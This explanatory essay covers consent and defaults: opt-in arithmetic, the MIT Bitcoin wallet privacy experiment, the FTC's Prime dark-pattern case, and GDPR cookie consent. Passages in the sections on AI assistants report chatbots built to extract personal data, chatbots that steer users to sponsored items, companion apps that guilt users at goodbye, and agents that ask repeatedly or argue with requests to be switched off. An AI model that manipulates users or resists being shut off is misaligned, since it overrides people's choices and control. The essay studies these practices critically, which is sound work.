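If the feature is off until people ask for it, a company still learns little from the customers who leave it off. Suppose the same 300 customers want it, but 90% of them never get around to turning it on. Then 30 people switch it on and 970 do not. Of those 970, 270 want the feature, or about 28%, which is again close to the 30% among all customers. A company would be wrong to take the low uptake as proof that nobody wanted the feature, just as it would be wrong to take 93% acceptance as proof that everybody did.

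A clear advantage of asking people to opt in is that using the feature reflects a choice. If nobody switches it on by accident, all 30 users want it, though they may still misunderstand what it does. When the feature is on by default, only the 70 people who switch it off have made their wishes clear.

Turning the feature on by default gives 630 people something they don't want, while leaving it off means 270 people go without something they do want. It should therefore be off by default unless missing a wanted feature is more than 2.3 times as bad as having an unwanted one (630 / 270).

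For a new voice or a better answer about the weather, turning the feature on for people who don't want it may be about as bad as leaving it off for people who do, and both mistakes are easy to correct. For a microphone or the power to buy things, turning on an unwanted feature will usually be worse. People who miss out lose a week's convenience if they turn it on next week, but nobody can take back a recording that a company has already shared. The company's incentives are different, because it gets 930 users if the feature is on by default and 30 if it is off.

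### The case for defaults

Amazon has to ship the Echo with some default settings, and it would be making a choice for its customers even if it left every new feature off. It could ask about each feature separately, but customers who had to answer forty questions during setup would answer carelessly. A customer who leaves these decisions to Amazon may have more important things to do.

People can also benefit from options they would never have selected. In the "Notify me" version of the survey experiment, 59.9% agreed to contact when "no contact" was preselected, compared with 88.5% when nothing was preselected. If the second figure is a fair measure of what people wanted, about 71% of those who declined under the "no contact" default would have liked to hear from the researchers ((88.5 − 59.9) / (100 − 59.9)). With the negative wording, the figure is about 48%. The groups were small, about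 40 people each, and the replication casts doubt on the effect. Still, these results give some reason to doubt that leaving an option off is always the respectful choice.

Something similar may be true of Alexa+. Many people who would have ignored an invitation will have found that they like it, and an older person who struggles with menus may gain more from a conversational assistant than the enthusiasts who joined Early Access. Amazon could also argue that a member who dislikes the upgrade can undo it. That reduces the harm, provided the command works, but it doesn't make silence better evidence of consent. Chandrashekar and colleagues told some participants in the organ donation experiment that they would have to reconfirm their registration after three years, and the default influenced them about as much as it did the others.

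This is a good argument for switching some features on, but it depends on users benefiting, and a company that makes it should be prepared to show that they do. Amazon could have asked a random sample of Prime members to choose between the two assistants, with a plain description of each and neither preselected. If most had chosen Alexa+, Amazon would have had a good reason to make it the default for everyone else, although it could not have claimed that each of them had consented. The sample would also represent only Prime members. Ring's Search Party, a camera feature that is also on by default, affects people who never had an account where they could switch it off.

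## The MIT digital wallet experiment: stated privacy preferences and actual choices

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded both students' privacy preferences and their choices. Researchers need both to learn how many people leave on a feature they don't want. In the fall of 2014, a student club used money from alumni to offer all 4,494 undergraduates $100 each in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. Before choosing a digital wallet to hold the money, these students rated from 1 to 5 how much it mattered whether their peers, the wallet's provider and the government could track their transactions.

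The club wanted to get the currency circulating on campus, but signing up also involved several choices about privacy, and the sign-up pages varied randomly among students. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used those differences to test what influenced students' choices and whether their ratings predicted those choices. The paradox in the title is the gap between how much people say they value privacy and what they do to protect it. *MIS Quarterly* published a revised version with Alex Moehring as a fourth author, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026).

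### Friends' addresses for a pizza

The sign-up form asked every student to list five friends whose Bitcoin addresses they would like to know. A randomly chosen half also got a second request, which offered a free pizza to share with friends and asked for three names. The researchers counted a student as protecting their friends if every email address the student entered was invalid. Among the 1,543 students who got both requests, 5.3% entered only invalid addresses when no pizza was offered, and 2.5% did so when it was.

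That is a drop of more than half, but the base was very small, so it amounts to about 44 students. Nearly 95% had named at least one real friend before anyone offered them pizza, so the offer reveals little about what those students would have done for a reward. Besides offering pizza, the second request asked for fewer names and gave students a reason to want their friends contacted, because they could share the pizza only with friends whose addresses were real.

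The gap between these students and the public is bigger. In a consumer survey that Athey and colleagues cite, 60% said they would never feel comfortable sharing their list of contacts. Part of the gap comes from the requests themselves, because a phone's whole contact list exposes far more than the names of a few classmates whose addresses MIT already kept in an online directory. Nobody asked the friends for permission to share their information, and the same happens when someone connects an address book to a household agent.

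### The order of the wallets

The students could choose among four wallets, none of which offered privacy from everyone. Bank-like wallets, such as Circle and Coinbase, connect to an ordinary bank account. They hide customers' transactions from the public by pooling them, but the company sees everything and may have to share it with the government. Electrum, an open-source wallet, works without an intermediary and is harder for the government to track, but its transactions appear on Bitcoin's public ledger under pseudonyms, and researchers can sometimes identify the people behind them.

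The page listed the wallets in random order. When a bank-like wallet came first, 78% of students chose one, compared with 65% when it did not. Electrum's share was 12% when it came first and 8% otherwise. If nobody avoids a wallet because it is at the top, then 65% of students would choose a bank-like wallet in any order, 13% would choose one only if it came first, and 22% would choose something else regardless. So about one in six (13/78) of the students who chose a bank-like wallet when one was listed first did so because of its position.

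Half the students saw only a short description of each wallet. The other half also saw a comparison of the wallets' privacy, security and convenience. The table shows the percentage of students who chose each kind of wallet. The percentages are calculated from the regression results in Athey, Catalini and Tucker's slides for a 2018 Federal Trade Commission conference.

| Wallets offering most privacy from | Short description, listed first | Short description, listed lower | Full comparison, listed first | Full comparison, listed lower |
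|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public (bank-like) | 73% | 56% | 82% | 74% |
| The wallet's provider | 38% | 19% | 19% | 12% |
| The government (Electrum) | 9% | 7% | 15% | 9% |

The full comparison reduced the order effect from about 18 percentage points to 8 in the first two rows. In the third row the effect grew, but chance could explain the increase. Information therefore weakened the effect of order but did not eliminate it, even in a group where a third rated themselves strong programmers.

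The comparison also changed what students chose, by about as much as the order did. Averaged over all the orders, it raised the share choosing a bank-like wallet from 64% to 78% and cut the share choosing a wallet that hid their transactions from the provider from 29% to 16%. Perhaps the students were responding to convenience, since the comparison also covered recovering lost money and converting Bitcoin to dollars. Still, at least one in seven of the students who saw only the short descriptions would probably have chosen differently with more facts. That is as serious a problem for informed consent as the order effect, and an experiment that varied only the order would not have detected it.

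The students' privacy ratings barely predicted which wallet they chose. When Electrum was listed first, 12.4% of those who rated privacy from the government as important chose it, compared with 11.7% of the rest. The order of the wallets and the offer of pizza also swayed students who cared about privacy about as much as everyone else. The measure is crude, because the researchers sorted students into just two groups on each question and counted anyone who skipped a question as caring a lot. Regrouping or dropping those who skipped made no difference, however. The ratings also concerned the tracking of wallet transactions specifically, and the students gave them just before choosing a wallet.

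### Reassurance about encryption

The third test involved PGP, a program that encrypts messages so that only the recipient can read them. All the students read a description of it, and a random half also read a passage on how encryption keeps out "prying eyes", including those of governments. In this project, PGP protected only the message in which a student sent the researchers a wallet address, not anything the student later bought or sold.

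Students who read the extra passage then took slightly fewer steps to protect their privacy. The share who used a mixing service, which pools transactions to make them harder to trace, fell from 2.3% to 1.2%. Among users of bank-like wallets, the share who withheld their phone number and home address from the provider fell from 69% to 66%, and the share who did not link a bank account fell from 88% to 85%.

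Athey and colleagues suggest that the passage gave students an illusion of protection. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 95% confidence interval for each of the three effects includes zero, and the result for mixing depends on only about 34 students who used a mixing service. The researchers called these results "only suggestive" in 2017, but in the abstract of the 2026 version they list reassuring but irrelevant information, alongside convenience and small incentives, as a reason people give up private data. Meta's assurances about Muse's privacy may well make people less careful about what they connect to it, but this experiment only weakly supports that idea.

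### Distorted choices or exaggerated concern

Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their results could support two opposite policies. Small rewards, obstacles and reassurances may lead people to act against their real preferences. In that case, people need more protection than they get from notice and consent, the regulatory model in which a firm discloses its practices and the person's agreement makes them permissible. Alternatively, people's choices may show what they want better than their survey answers do. Saying that privacy matters takes no effort, and if people's concern fades as soon as protecting their privacy takes any, lawmakers should not base expensive rules on surveys.

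Several scholars have used "revealed preferences", the economists' term for preferences shown through choices, to argue against stricter privacy law. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, quotes the law professor James Cooper, who points out that surveys show only that privacy, like most things, has some value, and not what people would trade for it. When researchers have studied such trades, they have often found that people would give up very little. Gmail users rated the automated scanning of their email 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything to avoid it, and half of those would pay no more than about $15 a year. In a German experiment, nearly all the buyers of a DVD chose a shop that charged one euro less but asked for their date of birth and monthly income. A bias towards saving money cannot explain why buyers showed no preference for the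 shop that asked for less information when both charged the same, a result reported in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026).

When students in the MIT experiment got more information, more of them chose wallets that let a company see their transactions, although 55% had rated privacy from the provider as important. If ignorance had been the main reason for choosing those wallets, more information should have led fewer students to choose them. But 55% of participants tried the optional extra step of encrypting their message to the researchers, so they probably did care about privacy. About half of those who tried gave up because they could not get the encryption to work.

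Solove rejects both views because he thinks there is no paradox to explain. In a survey, people say how much they value privacy in general, while in a purchase they judge the risk of giving one piece of data to one recipient. If someone tells an online bookshop her favorite book for a $1 discount, she shows only that she thought the risk of telling that shop was worth $1 that day, not that she values her privacy, or even that fact about herself, at $1. She might refuse a much larger sum from her boss if the book attacked her employer. Solove also notes that people can value a right they don't use, as non-voters may value the right to vote.

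His argument explains the pizza result well. The 60% in the survey were probably imagining a company copying their contacts, while the students were giving a few names to people at their own university. His argument also helps explain the wallet choices, because few students had much in their wallets to hide. By February 2016 only about 13% were using Bitcoin regularly, and nearly half had left the original $100 untouched. A student could object strongly to financial surveillance and still not bother to protect an account they never intended to use.

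Solove would find it harder to explain why the order of the wallets affected students' choices. The ratings were specific, and moving a wallet up the page does not change its risks. Students who said privacy mattered were swayed no less than the others. This counts against the possible reply that the swayed students saw little difference between the wallets and took the first acceptable one, since students who cared about privacy should then have been swayed less. Either those students cared less than their ratings suggested, or they cared but didn't look closely. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody went back to the students, told them what their wallet exposed, and offered to switch it for them. A company could do this cheaply to learn whether its users accept an agent's permissions.

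### What a price for privacy measures

The price people put on privacy can depend on how a choice is presented, so their choices may not reveal how much they value it. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested this with 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. The women could have a $10 gift card that left no record under their name or a $12 card that linked their purchases to them. Of those first given the $10 card, 52% kept it rather than take $2 more for their data, while only 10% of those first given the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

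The difference is striking because both groups faced the same final options. For most goods, people want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, on average 2.92 times as much, according to Cofone. In the gift card experiment the ratio was 5.47. That figure deserves little weight because it assumes that every woman valued her data at either $2 or nothing, which makes it little more than a comparison of 52% with 10%. A survey by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein found a wider gap. People would pay $5 a month for data privacy but wanted $80 a month to give it up.

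People do not always demand a high price for their information, even when they start out with their privacy intact. *When 25 Cents is too much* (Grossklags and Acquisti, 2007) reports an earlier experiment in which participants almost always sold their information and rarely paid to protect it, even when the sum was only 25 cents. The kind of data and who receives it seem to matter at least as much as who starts with the right to it.

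All this weakens the revealed-preference case. Suppose a company installs an agent with access to the family's messages and charges $2 a month to switch that access off. If one family in ten pays, the company may conclude that the other nine place little value on private messages. If the company had instead left access off and offered families $2 a month to turn it on, half might have refused. Neither result gives the true price of privacy, and the company cannot justify turning access on by default by pointing to how few families paid, because the default helped produce that result. This is the same reference-point effect described for Alexa+.

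People may also prefer not to know what they are giving up. Svirsky (2022) offered participants a choice between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, where one of the two options also meant sharing their Facebook profile. They could click a button to find out which, instantly and for free, but 56% did not click and only 40% kept their profile private. Yet when people could see the trade-off, they would give up nearly an hour's wages to keep the same profile private. This is a problem for consent that relies on disclosure, because a "learn more" link beside a permission can meet a legal requirement while most users deliberately avoid opening it. The result also casts doubt on the claim that people who take the money don't care about privacy.

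Cofone argues that uncertainty explains most of this behavior. People cannot tell how likely a privacy harm is, so they give it little weight compared with the immediate trouble of avoiding it. To test whether uncertainty or temptation was the cause, he offered 357 Americans a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 one if a website could publish their name and favorite drink. They could decide at once or wait a week for details of the website. He reasoned that someone who fears temptation should pay to commit early to the private voucher, while someone who is uncertain should pay to wait. When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% still waited. When deciding early cost a dollar, 10% still chose the private voucher early and 61% waited, up from 22% when neither option cost extra.

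Cofone takes this as evidence for uncertainty, but his experiment supports it only weakly. The difference between 14.4% and 10% is well within chance. The large shift towards waiting may simply show that people wanted the extra dollar, especially since those who had been happy to publish their names shifted too. And when waiting was free, 53% chose publication at once without asking to hear more. His practical advice, to make disclosure clearer and decisions easier to revise later, is still sensible on other grounds. Both changes would help someone who regrets connecting an agent to their email.

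### Experiments with AI assistants

Recent studies of AI assistants suggest that how much people disclose depends on the kind of data, much as Solove would expect. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 277 chatbot users said how often they shared ten kinds of personal data. Many shared details of their jobs and education, while few shared passwords, criminal records, or religious or political views. People who ran a language model on their own computer reported sharing more of most kinds, perhaps because they felt more in control.

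These are self-reports, so they may contain the same gap between what people say and what they do that the MIT experiment was meant to measure. They also concern what people type, whereas a household agent can obtain the same data without the person deciding to enter it. Someone who would never tell a chatbot their religion may connect a calendar that records every service they attend. People may also let an agent use their password manager even though they would never type a password into a chat.

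People can also reveal more in conversation than they planned to. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal data. These chatbots got significantly more information from people. The most effective ones used reciprocity, the social habit of giving something back to someone who shares with us, and they also did the most to keep users from noticing the risk. Users' awareness of risk often did not match their willingness to disclose. This extends the privacy paradox from forms to conversation, though most companies have no reason to build an assistant as manipulative as these. In homes, a friendly voice assistant might have some of the same effect without anyone intending it.

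*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent joined a group discussion on each participant's behalf, using real personal information that the participant had supplied. The researchers varied what information the agent could draw on and how freely it could act, then asked participants about their privacy concerns, trust and willingness to use it. People's reactions are more believable when the agent uses their real data than when they respond to imaginary scenarios. But the study still relied on participants to report their willingness to use the agent, and the MIT experiment showed how poorly such reports can predict what people choose. A useful next experiment would record participants' stated limits, let them set up an agent with their own accounts, and check whether the permissions they granted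 stayed within those limits.

### From wallets to households

The order effect probably carries over to households in some form. People setting up an agent also choose from a list, often in a hurry, and many of them will know less about the options than the MIT undergraduates did. But the size of the effect could be quite different. The students were choosing between unfamiliar wallets for money they had been given. A parent deciding whether an agent may unlock the front door has more at stake and a better idea of what could go wrong. An option's place on the screen should therefore affect that decision less than a decision about whether the agent may keep voice recordings.

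A wallet also does less than an agent. It exposes a record of its owner's choices, and the owner may never find out who looked at it. An agent makes its own choices, and a household can see some of its mistakes directly, as when Robb's buyer arrived at the door. Households may therefore learn from experience in a way the students could not, and change their settings after the first mistake they notice. That will work for wrong deliveries and unwanted bookings, but not for an agent that quietly passes on what it hears, which is closer to the students' situation.

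People who set up a device carelessly may not make up for it by being more guarded later, for example by avoiding talk about money near a listening speaker. *Choice Architecture, Framing, and Cascaded Privacy Choices* reports experiments in which people first chose their disclosure settings and then decided how much to reveal. The way the settings were framed changed what people chose, and the researchers found no evidence that people then compensated by revealing less. If households behave the same way, choices made on the setup screen affect the privacy of all later conversations, including those of people who never saw the screen.

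Each student also had their own wallet, whereas a household shares its agent, and the person who installs it may be the one least bothered by it.

The MIT page listed the wallets in random order, so no provider gained from the order on average, and the 13-percentage-point effect arose without anyone trying to exploit the layout. A company that sells an agent decides which option comes first, and it can test thousands of versions of the screen to find the one that gets the most people to agree.

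## Amazon Prime: sign-up screens that steer people towards yes

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that the company had learned that some people were signing up for Prime, its paid membership, by accident and kept the sign-up screens anyway. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion. The case concerns a subscription rather than an AI agent, but it shows in detail how interface designs known as dark patterns steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

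### Joining at the checkout

The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes Amazon's checkout page by page. In the version used until October 2022, Amazon preselected free same-day delivery with a Prime trial on the page listing delivery options. The page did not state Prime's price or that membership renews automatically. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) clarifies that continuing did not enroll anyone immediately. The shopper next chose how to pay for the goods, and then had to start the trial or decline it.

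Shoppers who had picked ordinary delivery saw a similar page, and they too had to answer before going on. In one version, a large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and the link to refuse was blue and read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The button started a 30-day trial, after which Amazon charged $12.99 a month (later $14.99) until the member canceled. Amazon put that price in small print at the bottom of the page. Anyone who pressed the button joined Prime, even if they then abandoned the purchase.

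Shoppers who declined Prime could see the offer again on the final checkout page, in a box with the words "No commitments" and in a delivery option that came with Prime. After a redesign in October 2022, some customers who declined one offer at checkout saw three more before they paid. On phones, the sign-up button stayed in a panel over the lower half of the screen, so people could join without scrolling down to read that membership renews.

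The FTC alleges that many of these people did not know they had joined Prime. Someone who presses a button about shipping may well think she is only choosing a delivery speed. When Amazon surveyed people who had canceled, some said they had never meant to sign up, though the number is redacted in the public complaint. The FTC also alleges that Amazon introduced clearer screens in September 2020 and decided in December to withdraw them because they reduced sign-ups. Jamil Ghani, the vice president in charge of Prime, wrote afterwards that changes such as showing the price outside the terms and making the option to decline more prominent had "a significant negative impact".

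That fall in sign-ups doesn't show how many people had been joining by accident. Some of the people who no longer joined would probably have misread the old screen, while others may have understood it but found it easier to say no once they could see how. Amazon could have separated the two groups by asking new members, under each version, whether they knew what they had joined. In September 2020 it estimated how many subscribers didn't know they were members, but that figure is also blacked out in the complaint.

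### Leaving

Amazon called its cancellation process Iliad and used it in the United States from 2016 until the spring of 2023. Pressing "End Membership" only opened the first of three pages. Amazon used the first page to remind members of their benefits and the second to offer other plans, including discounts for students and people on government assistance. The third had buttons to pause, keep or end the membership. All three pages also had buttons that exited the process without cancelling. The FTC counted at least six clicks to cancel on a computer, compared with one or two to join, and alleges that Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented.

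Amazon replied that Iliad, its online cancellation process, was simple and that members could also cancel by phone, chat or email. It had studies in which consumers could readily find, understand and complete Iliad. The FTC had evidence that members very rarely used the other routes, and that many people who gave up on Iliad used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days. Those people would presumably have used the membership if Amazon's reminders had persuaded them to stay.

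### What the court decided and what Amazon agreed to

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. Amazon argued that Prime was not such a sale, because members accept once, by pressing a button. The judge disagreed on September 17, 2025, because Amazon keeps charging members who do nothing. He also ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He left the other questions for a jury, because the evidence could support either side.

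| Issue | What the FTC alleged | What the court found | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Amazon obscured the price and renewal and disclosed them too late | Too late; a jury should decide whether they were clear | Price and renewal on the sign-up page, before Amazon collects billing details |
| Consent | Amazon enrolled millions of people without their knowledge | Left to the jury | Express informed consent, a button that mentions Prime, and a clear way to decline |
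| Leaving | Amazon made canceling deliberately hard | Left to the jury | A simple way to cancel through the same medium the person used to join |

The parties settled as the trial was starting, so no jury decided whether Prime members had given informed consent. Jurors would have heard evidence for Amazon that shoppers understand what an orange button beside a "No thanks" link does. Several employees had also testified that only a few people joined unintentionally.

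In the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), Amazon neither admits nor denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company and its executives "have always followed the law" (TheWrap, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations*), although the judge had found a violation eight days earlier. Amazon also says it had already made the required changes, some of them years before (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025).

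The $2.5 billion consists of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people, so the refund money comes to about $43 each. Amazon first sent automatic payments of up to $51 to people who had joined through a challenged sign-up screen and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. A revised order in 2026 raised the maximum payment to $200 and the benefit limit to 20. By September 2026 Amazon had refunded more than $845 million, and the FTC says automatic payments will continue through April 2027.

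The refund rules treat low use as a sign that someone didn't want Prime. This is a reasonable way to issue refunds quickly, but it will miss some people, because a shopper can receive thirty fast deliveries in a year without realizing that she pays a monthly fee for them.

### Five ways to get a yes

The FTC sorts Amazon's designs under six overlapping headings. For example, it lists the faint link for declining under both "obstruction" and "misdirection". It is clearer to sort the designs by how each one gets people to agree or keeps them subscribed.

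Preselecting an option, such as the delivery option that came with Prime, gets agreement from people who do nothing, while hiding the way to refuse works on people who want to say no but can't see how. The FTC had evidence that some shoppers saw no way to finish their purchase without clicking the orange button.

Repeated asking works because a person has to refuse every time but only has to accept once. Suppose someone has a 5% chance of saying yes each time an app asks, from fatigue or a slip of the finger. If the app asks once a week, the chance that she has agreed within 14 weeks is about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real people vary more than this, and some will never agree, but a "yes" to the fourteenth request is weaker evidence of what someone wants than a "yes" to the first.

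Shaming wording makes people decline in terms that sound foolish. The phrase "I do not want fast, free shipping" can also mislead, because some orders qualified for free shipping without Prime. Making it hard to cancel keeps people subscribed after they have changed their minds, which defeats the requirement that people be able to withdraw consent.

Hiding the price is a separate problem that can accompany any of these. A shopper may deliberately choose a trial without knowing that she will pay for it next month.

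### How much the designs change choices

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured the effect of such designs on a sample of 1,963 American adults chosen to resemble the population. After a survey about privacy, the researchers told participants that they were being signed up for an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then either $2.99 or $8.99 a month. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody was charged, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

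People in the control group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. In the mild condition, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was preselected, or "Other options". To refuse, people had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then pick a reason. In this group, 25.8% accepted. In the aggressive condition, people who tried to refuse also had to wait out countdowns on pages about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded final question, and 41.9% accepted.

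The researchers assigned people at random, so about 11% of each group would presumably have accepted on the plain screen. If so, about 56% of those who accepted in the mild condition, and 73% in the aggressive one, agreed only because of the design. The higher price did not noticeably reduce acceptance, which suggests that many people were not considering the price.

The mild designs may be more worrying than the aggressive ones. The aggressive version angered people, so a company that used it would risk losing customers, but the mild version caused no such backlash. Less educated participants were also significantly more susceptible to the mild version. Education made little difference in the survey-panel experiment on defaults. It may have mattered here because refusing took several steps and some careful reading.

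In a second experiment with several thousand people, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked best. Loaded wording had a moderate effect, and "act now" messages had none. If this holds elsewhere, regulators should worry more about missing prices than about "No thanks" links worded to make people feel guilty.

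Design can steer even people who are trying to protect their privacy. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues asked participants to choose the most private settings they could on a video-streaming site. Obstruction, preselection, confusing wording and repeated asking still led many of them to give up information. Someone setting up a speaker while making dinner can't be expected to have as clear a goal or pay as much attention as these participants did.

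### Assistants that ask out loud

A conversational assistant can steer people without a screen. In a 2026 study, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro had about 2,000 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to promote the sponsored books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% when the search engine placed them prominently. Most people didn't notice the steering, and labeling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce it. Choosing a free book is a small decision, though, and people may resist more when an assistant asks to read their email.

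Assistants can also make it harder to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint about something the user would miss. In their experiments, these replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Companion apps profit from long conversations. A company that sells groceries through an agent may have less reason to prolong them, but it has other reasons to keep users or get them to connect another account.

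The table applies the five mechanisms to household agents and separates what people have reported from what is only possible.

| Mechanism | How it could work in a household agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | The company switches the agent on, and the user has to switch it off | Documented: Amazon moved Prime members to Alexa+ |
| Hidden refusal | The agent offers to "handle these from now on" without mentioning that the user could approve each one | Possible |
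| Repeated asking | The agent asks for the same access again after the user has refused | Documented on Prime's screens; possible for agents |
| Shaming wording | The agent remarks that it could have prevented a late fee if the user had let it read her email | Possible |
| Obstructed exit | The agent ignores or argues with a request to switch it off | A few Alexa+ users reported this; nobody knows how common it is |

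Speech makes several of these techniques easier. A screen can show "yes" and "no" side by side, but a voice assistant has to mention one first and may leave the other out. Listeners can't glance at the terms or easily compare the new request with last week's. Other people may also be in the room, and a parent may find it hard to refuse something the assistant has just offered the children.

An agent can also choose when to ask. Amazon offered Prime at the checkout, when shoppers wanted to finish. A household agent might know when someone is tired or in a hurry, and it can ask for a standing permission just after doing her a favor. For example, after recovering $300 on a television, it might offer to watch all her purchases if she connects her email. She may agree out of gratitude, much as people told more to the chatbots that used reciprocity. The earlier complaints about Alexa+ and Muse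 do not include this kind of timing, so for now it is a risk rather than a known practice.

Asking at the right moment can also improve consent. A person who has just seen an agent recover $300 understands what it would do with her receipts far better than she did during setup. The danger is asking when she is least able to think about the answer, or asking for much more than the task needs. If the agent needs one receipt, it should ask only for that receipt and leave any request for the whole inbox until later.

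### Persuasion and screens that defeat consent

It is fair to object that all design steers people, since every button needs a color and every list needs an order. The MIT students' choices depended on an order that nobody had designed to influence them. Researchers have not settled where ordinary design becomes a dark pattern. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 papers, along with laws and regulatory materials, and found no single definition.

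A good test of whether a screen persuades or misleads people is whether it would still work if everyone understood it perfectly. A banner that says "Free delivery for $14.99 a month", above a bright "Join Prime" button and a visible "No thanks", would still attract people who want free delivery, so it is persuasion, however cheerful it looks. A button that mentions only shipping would lose everyone who had pressed it without realizing that it started a subscription. By this test, the orange color was probably the smallest problem with Prime's screens, because shoppers can know what a bright button is for and still not know that "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" means joining Prime.

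This test doesn't catch repeated asking or obstructed exits, which can wear down people who understand what is happening. A better test for these is to compare the effort of saying yes with the effort of saying no. Refusing or leaving should take about as little effort as agreeing, unless the extra step helps the person. One page offering a cheaper plan may help a member who is leaving because of the price, but asking her to confirm again on the next page gives her no new information.

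Extra effort can also protect people when it makes it harder to say yes. The extra clicks that Apple now requires for Full Disk Access slow down a decision that is hard to undo, though the same clicks would look like obstruction on a cancellation page. Apple may also gain if the screens discourage people from using rival agents, so it should have to show that users who want to grant access can still do so without much trouble.

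Some people will misread even the plainest consent screen. If one user in twenty turns on a weather briefing by accident, it does little harm, but that error rate would be far too high for permission to unlock the front door.

The settlement would not resolve these questions for agents, because it covers only Prime memberships in the United States and its rules for the sign-up pages do not limit how often Amazon may ask. A household agent could sensibly treat a refusal as lasting until the user raises the subject or asks for something that needs the access. If a user has refused to connect her email and later asks the agent to find a receipt, it can reasonably ask again.

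## Cookie banners and privacy notices: consent law in practice

Amazon's settlement covers a single subscription, but general privacy law applies to any company that handles personal data, including one that sells a household agent. Much of that law relies on consent. Since 2018, Europe has tested a strict standard of consent on a very large scale, mostly through cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask whether a website may track its visitors.

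### What counts as agreement

Under notice and consent, the usual US model, users can agree by pressing a button, not objecting, or simply continuing to use the service (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*). Twenty-one states also let people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data (Sherman and Kraczon, 2026, *Good Luck Opting Out*), but silence generally counts as consent until they do. Under this model, Echo owners who received Amazon's email about voice recordings agreed to the change by continuing to talk to Alexa.

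European Union law requires much more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it through a statement or a clear action. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains how courts and regulators interpret those words. Refusing should be as easy as accepting. People must be able to consent to each purpose separately, and they cannot give blanket consent. The company must name every organization that will process the data. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the company must be able to prove that each person consented.

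The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard to defaults in its October 2019 Planet49 ruling. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany, and its entry page had a pre-ticked box for consenting to advertising cookies. The court ruled that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count either, because consent has to be separate from whatever else the person is doing. The court reasoned that nobody can tell whether someone who left the box ticked had read the text beside it, or had even noticed the box. For the same reason, it is hard to learn much from customers who left Alexa+ on.

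### When a company does not need consent

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. A company can also use data that it needs to perform a contract with the person, or rely on a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. An online shop can therefore remember what is in a customer's basket without asking, but it needs permission to track her for advertising.

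The largest published experiments on cookie banners began without the participants' consent. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) recorded how 82,890 people responded to banners on a German-language shopping website. The researchers didn't ask first because most visitors would have ignored the request, biasing the results. They relied on the public interest in research, another of the six grounds. That seems fair for a low-risk study that the website described in its privacy policy, but companies can use the same flexibility for purposes their users might object to. AI companies often rely on legitimate interest to train models on personal data, though lawyers dispute whether the law allows this, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*.

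For a household agent, contract will sometimes fit better than consent as the legal ground for using data. If a user asks an agent to book a dentist appointment, it has to read her calendar, and a pop-up asking for permission would add little. The company would find it much harder to argue that booking the appointment requires it to keep the calendar for advertising. A strict definition of consent protects people only when the company cannot rely on another legal ground.

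### What visitors to one website clicked

Utz and colleagues ran three experiments between November 2018 and March 2019. The first varied only the position of a banner with "accept" and "decline" buttons. The banner got a response from 37.1% of visitors when it was in the bottom-left corner and from 2.9% when it was a bar across the top. The corner banner probably did better because it covered the text people had come to read. If the website had treated silence as consent, it would have counted almost everyone shown the top bar as consenting.

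Many websites treated silence as consent. In a sample of 1,000 banners collected from popular EU websites in August 2018, 86% offered at most a button to confirm.

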